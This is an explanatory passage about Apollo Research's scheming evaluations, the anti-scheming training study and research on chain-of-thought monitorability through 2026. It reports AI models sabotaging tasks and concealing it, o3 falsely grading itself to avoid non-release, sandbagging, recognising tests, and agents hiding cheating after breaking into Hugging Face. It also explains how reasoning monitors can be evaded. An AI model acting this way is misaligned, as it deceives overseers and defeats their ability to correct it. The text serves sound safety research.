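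OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the researchers, so they gave the model a place to write short notes whenever it used a tool. Some of the notes explicitly mentioned sabotage. Meinke took this as good evidence that the behaviour was not accidental, but acknowledged that nobody could guarantee the notes matched the hidden reasoning. Apollo had also changed its tests since examining the earlier o1-preview, so Meinke could not tell how much of the difference between the two models was real.

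### The role-play objection

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. They argued that telling a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then placing an obstacle in its way is much like setting up a story about a scheming machine, and the model may only be continuing that story. If so, the results would be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

Labenz replied that any developer building on o1 could give it goals as Apollo had, and that these goals would sometimes conflict with what OpenAI or users wanted. Labenz estimated that even if scheming were a thousand times rarer in practice, it would affect hundreds or thousands of users a day. That figure depends on a guess about how often such conflicts arise, which the tests did not measure. Hobbhahn told Fortune (2025) that users were also reporting lies and invented evidence, and that "what we're observing is a real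 phenomenon".

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They saw similar weaknesses in the scheming literature, including descriptions of model behaviour in human terms, too few control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They did not argue that the risk was imaginary, and they recommended more rigorous experiments.

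Apollo conceded part of this in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, writing that its tests mix up what a model can do with what it tends to do. Apollo found it hard to base real-world recommendations on the results. The 2024 study is therefore best read as evidence of ability. Hiding sabotage while playing a part still shows that a model can do it, which is enough to undermine a scheming-inability argument, but doesn't show how often the model would do so unprompted.

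The next study answered some of the criticism. It included tests that gave the model no goal. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a record of itself sandbagging, after learning that an honest grade would stop its release. In rare cases it decided that nobody could check its reasoning and gave a false grade. The researchers also read the reasoning behind every apparent case of deception and counted only those in which the model clearly intended to deceive. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn said this review took about six people several days, and that a looser standard would roughly double the rates.

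### Training models not to scheme, 2025

Apollo and OpenAI published that study in September 2025, with Balesni again as a co-author. The researchers tested whether training could remove covert behaviour. Because the models of the time did not pursue hidden goals consistently over long periods, they measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

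Scheming is difficult to train against. If a model appears to stop deceiving its testers, they can't tell from the test scores whether it has become honest or better at hiding its deception.

The researchers used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to apply a written set of rules in its reasoning. The rules took up about a page at most and told the model not to deceive or act covertly. The training had two stages:

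1. The models worked through tasks with the rules in view. The researchers kept the examples in which a model both behaved well and reasoned about the rules, then fine-tuned the models on these examples with the rules removed.
2. The models practised on similar tasks and received rewards for their actions alone. The researchers did not reward particular reasoning at this stage, because that could have taught the models to write whatever a grader wanted to read.

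In the main training tasks, a model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to stop and report the problem. A model could pass all of these by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in near-identical tasks that had an honest solution. They then ran 26 evaluations covering other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

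| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, although the models had trained on only one kind of them. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them and deceived anyway. Very rarely, they made up a rule that permitted the deception.

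The increase in test recognition makes the improvement harder to interpret. A model could get the same score by learning "do not deceive" or "do not deceive when this looks like a test", and only the first would help after release. To see whether recognition mattered, the researchers removed or inserted remarks about being tested in o3's reasoning. The model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested. Hobbhahn thought this probably could not explain the whole improvement. The share of o3's runs that mentioned a test rose by only about two percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than twelve. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the comparison does not show whether recognition explains the whole improvement.

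Test recognition also increased without any safety training, from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run meant only to improve capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month as the study, reached 54% on Apollo's strictest measure.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a secret goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This mostly suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases of sabotage. This was an easy version of the problem, because the researchers had not taught the model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a deceptively aligned model might. In a separate check, further capabilities training after the anti-scheming training raised o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo concluded that the method as studied would not be enough for future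 models.

### Scheming evaluation in late 2026

Apollo has continued to test models before release. Its published findings show less open misbehaviour in some recent models, but also more difficulty in judging what that means:

| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early version) | More strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sandbagging and strong test recognition |
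| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Declined to give a formal assessment |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Highest rate of test recognition so far |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models |

Low rates could mean that models are better aligned or that they are better at doing whatever they believe a grader rewards. In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them seek reward more. In October it published a study of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. Such reasoning is one component of deceptive alignment in the narrow sense, but does not prove it.

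By May 2026, Apollo Research had made evaluations its second priority. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explained that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and that Apollo would concentrate on whether and how training produces scheming. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as a company's employees, because those who test only the finished model miss what happens earlier. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer should be able to show that training did not reward subverting its safeguards, that strong tests found no tendency to subvert them, that no model tried to do so inside the company, and that monitors would catch the reasoning behind an attempt.

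An incident in July 2026 strengthened the case for this. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to conceal it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This was still a test, but nobody had designed it to elicit concealment, so the role-play objection is much weaker here.

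Hobbhahn testified at the same hearing on 30 September. His message in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) is that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading while capabilities grow. Asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a similar trend in the institute's own pre-release tests, where several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

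## The case for reading models' reasoning, and the departure from Apollo, 2025 to 2026

Much of what Apollo learned about scheming came from reading models' chains of thought. In July 2025, two months before the anti-scheming study came out, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could lose this source of evidence, and asked them to protect it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. The monitor is usually another AI system, which reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

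Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni, at Apollo, were equal first authors of the paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak said that Bowen Baker, Vlad Mikulik and Rohin Shah advised him and Balesni. The 41 authors included Evans, Hobbhahn and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They wrote as individuals, not for their employers.

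### Why models might reveal their reasoning

The argument is mainly about reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Training pushes an ordinary chatbot to make its chain of thought look helpful and harmless, like the rest of its output. But with a reasoning model, developers can choose to reward only the final answer. Training then doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good, so a plan to cheat may appear there even if training has removed any mention of it from the answers.

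On hard tasks, a model may have to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information can only move up through a fixed number of layers as the model produces each word. As with the bridge entity in two-hop questions, the model has to write down a result from a late layer before an early layer can use it. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory.

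People might still not understand what the model writes, since it could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues thought current models do not do this by default, because they learn from human text to use language much as people do.

Safety also depends on the most dangerous acts being hard enough to require such reasoning. This is plausible for sabotage, or for a model secretly copying itself to another computer, because both take planning. The paper leaves open whether it holds for all serious harms, especially as people trust AI with more high-stakes tasks. A model might also write out only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

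On easier tasks, models often reveal their intentions anyway. The paper quotes models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one explaining that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Written reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, which Balesni and three Apollo colleagues had studied in Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025. But revealing such thoughts on easy tasks is only a habit, and a model might drop it on learning that someone reads its reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning on these tasks is weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of monitoring's success came from this habit and how much from models needing to reason in writing.

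### What could make reasoning unreadable

Korbak and colleagues described four threats. The first was more reinforcement learning, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in clear English. Earlier experiments had found language models drifting away from it.

Developers could also train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or less offensive. A model penalized for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but still cheat. According to Korbak, Baker's research at OpenAI found that using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward makes the model harder to monitor. The authors did not want to rule out all training of this kind, since some of it might teach models to reason more safely.

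Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answers, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. If human raters see the chain of thought, their reactions to it can influence the rewards. Even using a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks may, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

The last threat is a change of architecture. Researchers are developing networks built for latent reasoning, which might not need to produce any reasoning as text. Korbak said this was probably the most worrying of the four threats.

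### What the paper asked of developers

The paper made three requests of companies building the most advanced models:

1. Develop standard evaluations of monitorability.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models.
3. Weigh the results alongside other measures when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Under the third request, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version, or might accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment. The authors took no position on whether companies should show chains of thought to the public. Users who saw them could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

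In posts that week, which an aggregator site copied, Balesni called the current transparency of models' reasoning "a great gift" and made the same three requests. The forum announcement of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligent systems. The hope was that monitoring would allow more time for research on capable models while people could still follow their reasoning.

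Several readers of the announcement welcomed the agreement between rival companies, though one pointed out that it "doesn't commit anyone to anything". Another expected developers to break any strict rule against training the chain of thought once such training became useful enough. That reader thought the paper was right to ask developers to weigh the downsides instead.

A more sceptical reader doubted that reasoning escapes the pressures on other output. The reader noted that users can get Claude to reason in Spanish about a question in English, or in a way that leads to a wrong answer, neither of which rewards for correct answers would explain. The reader also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model's ordinary output not to mention cheating. The model stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought as well, but continued to cheat. A co-author of the paper replied that the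 argument from necessity mattered much more, and that chains of thought would be worth studying even if developers had trained them to look harmless. This is a reasonable defence for hard tasks, but the experiment suggests that indirect pressure can already defeat a monitor on easier ones.

### Testing the proposal

When the paper appeared, there was no agreed way to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two inexpensive substitutes: legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, took a more direct approach with 13 evaluations of three types:

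| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor must work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Change the prompt, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with few valid solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Set a task whose result they can check for cheating or similar behaviour | Whether the model behaved that way |

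In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was an exception, with very low monitorability. Asking a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, but the models' new reasoning revealed more than their replies.

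OpenAI also checked the first of the paper's four threats. Monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. This is encouraging, but two runs are weak evidence about training on a much larger scale. In a separate experiment, a small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model takes extra computing and slightly lowers performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

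A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose. Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI, helped test this for the company's paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026. The researchers gave 13 models ordinary problems with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The leading models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often kept breaking the instruction after noticing that they were doing so.

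Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The results suggest that models of the time would have struggled to disguise their reasoning, although concealing a plan is a different task from avoiding a word. OpenAI did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

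### Problems with the evaluations

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data in April 2026 and corrected an earlier result. In an intervention test, the researchers run each question 30 times with a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, and 30 times without it. They measure the effect as TE = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of runs showing the behaviour of interest with and without the change. If a hint raises the share of runs giving the hinted answer from 20% to 50%, the effect is 0.3. The hint then accounts for about 60% (0.3/0.5) of the hinted answers, and a good monitor should find signs of it in about 60% of those runs.

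When the change has no real effect, chance alone will make p₁ larger than p₀ about half the time, and OpenAI's original method kept all those questions. On its sandbagging test, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that in many of these cases the model was not sandbagging, so there was nothing for the monitor to find. They now use some of the runs to pick questions with a clear effect and the rest to measure monitorability. The new method removed the false alarm, but it left too few questions to report any result for sandbagging late in the training run.

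Other researchers who ran the released tests found further problems. On three small DeepSeek models, hints had a clear enough effect on only about a fifth of the questions in one mathematics set and 3% to 5% in another. These usable questions also differed between models, which makes scores hard to compare. Another test used programming tasks that were supposed to be impossible without cheating. One task limited the program to 96 characters, though the reference solution had 1,317. A DeepSeek model wrote a correct 93-character program without cheating, but the test would have counted it as cheating.

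### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI's policy is to avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. However, in a May 2026 statement shared by its co-founder Greg Brockman (2026), the company disclosed that a limited amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading had affected released models.

A public dispute followed over GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well on multi-hop questions without chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). There were also reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that it might have deliberately limited visibility into the model's output to improve the model's abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race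 into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Greenblatt and Pachocki had both co-authored the 2025 paper.

Days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, conceded much of the underlying concern. OpenAI's evaluations indicated that its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
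- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

The second reason weakens the reassuring findings of the March 2026 study. The third weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require a model to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues had warned of both possibilities. Pachocki did not think the problems were insurmountable, and proposed combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

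### Which recommendations developers adopted

The first two requests have had the most visible effect. OpenAI built monitorability evaluations, released most of the data and added results to the system cards of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It promised to report results for future reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. Korbak said that system cards from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to discuss monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the proposals in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommended setting measurement standards and considering monitorability in development and release decisions.

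Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also report their model evaluations to the EU AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. TNW noted that OpenAI had signed.

There is less evidence that monitorability has changed what companies train or release. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it planned to use its evaluations to inform training and release decisions. It later released Astra, although TNW reported at the launch that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The paper had recommended that developers treat monitorability as one factor in these decisions, so the release alone does not show that OpenAI ignored the recommendation.

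### Leaving Apollo

Balesni left Apollo between July 2025, when the monitorability paper gave an Apollo affiliation and e-mail address, and early 2026. A copy of Apollo Research's *Team* page saved on 27 January 2026 lists Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer from the starting group but not Balesni. The anti-scheming study of September 2025 does not narrow the dates, because Balesni could have left before it was published.

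By April 2026, Balesni was describing Apollo as a past job and AI safety and alignment as current work, without naming an employer. No announcement of the departure, reason for it, new position or research paper from 2026 has been found.
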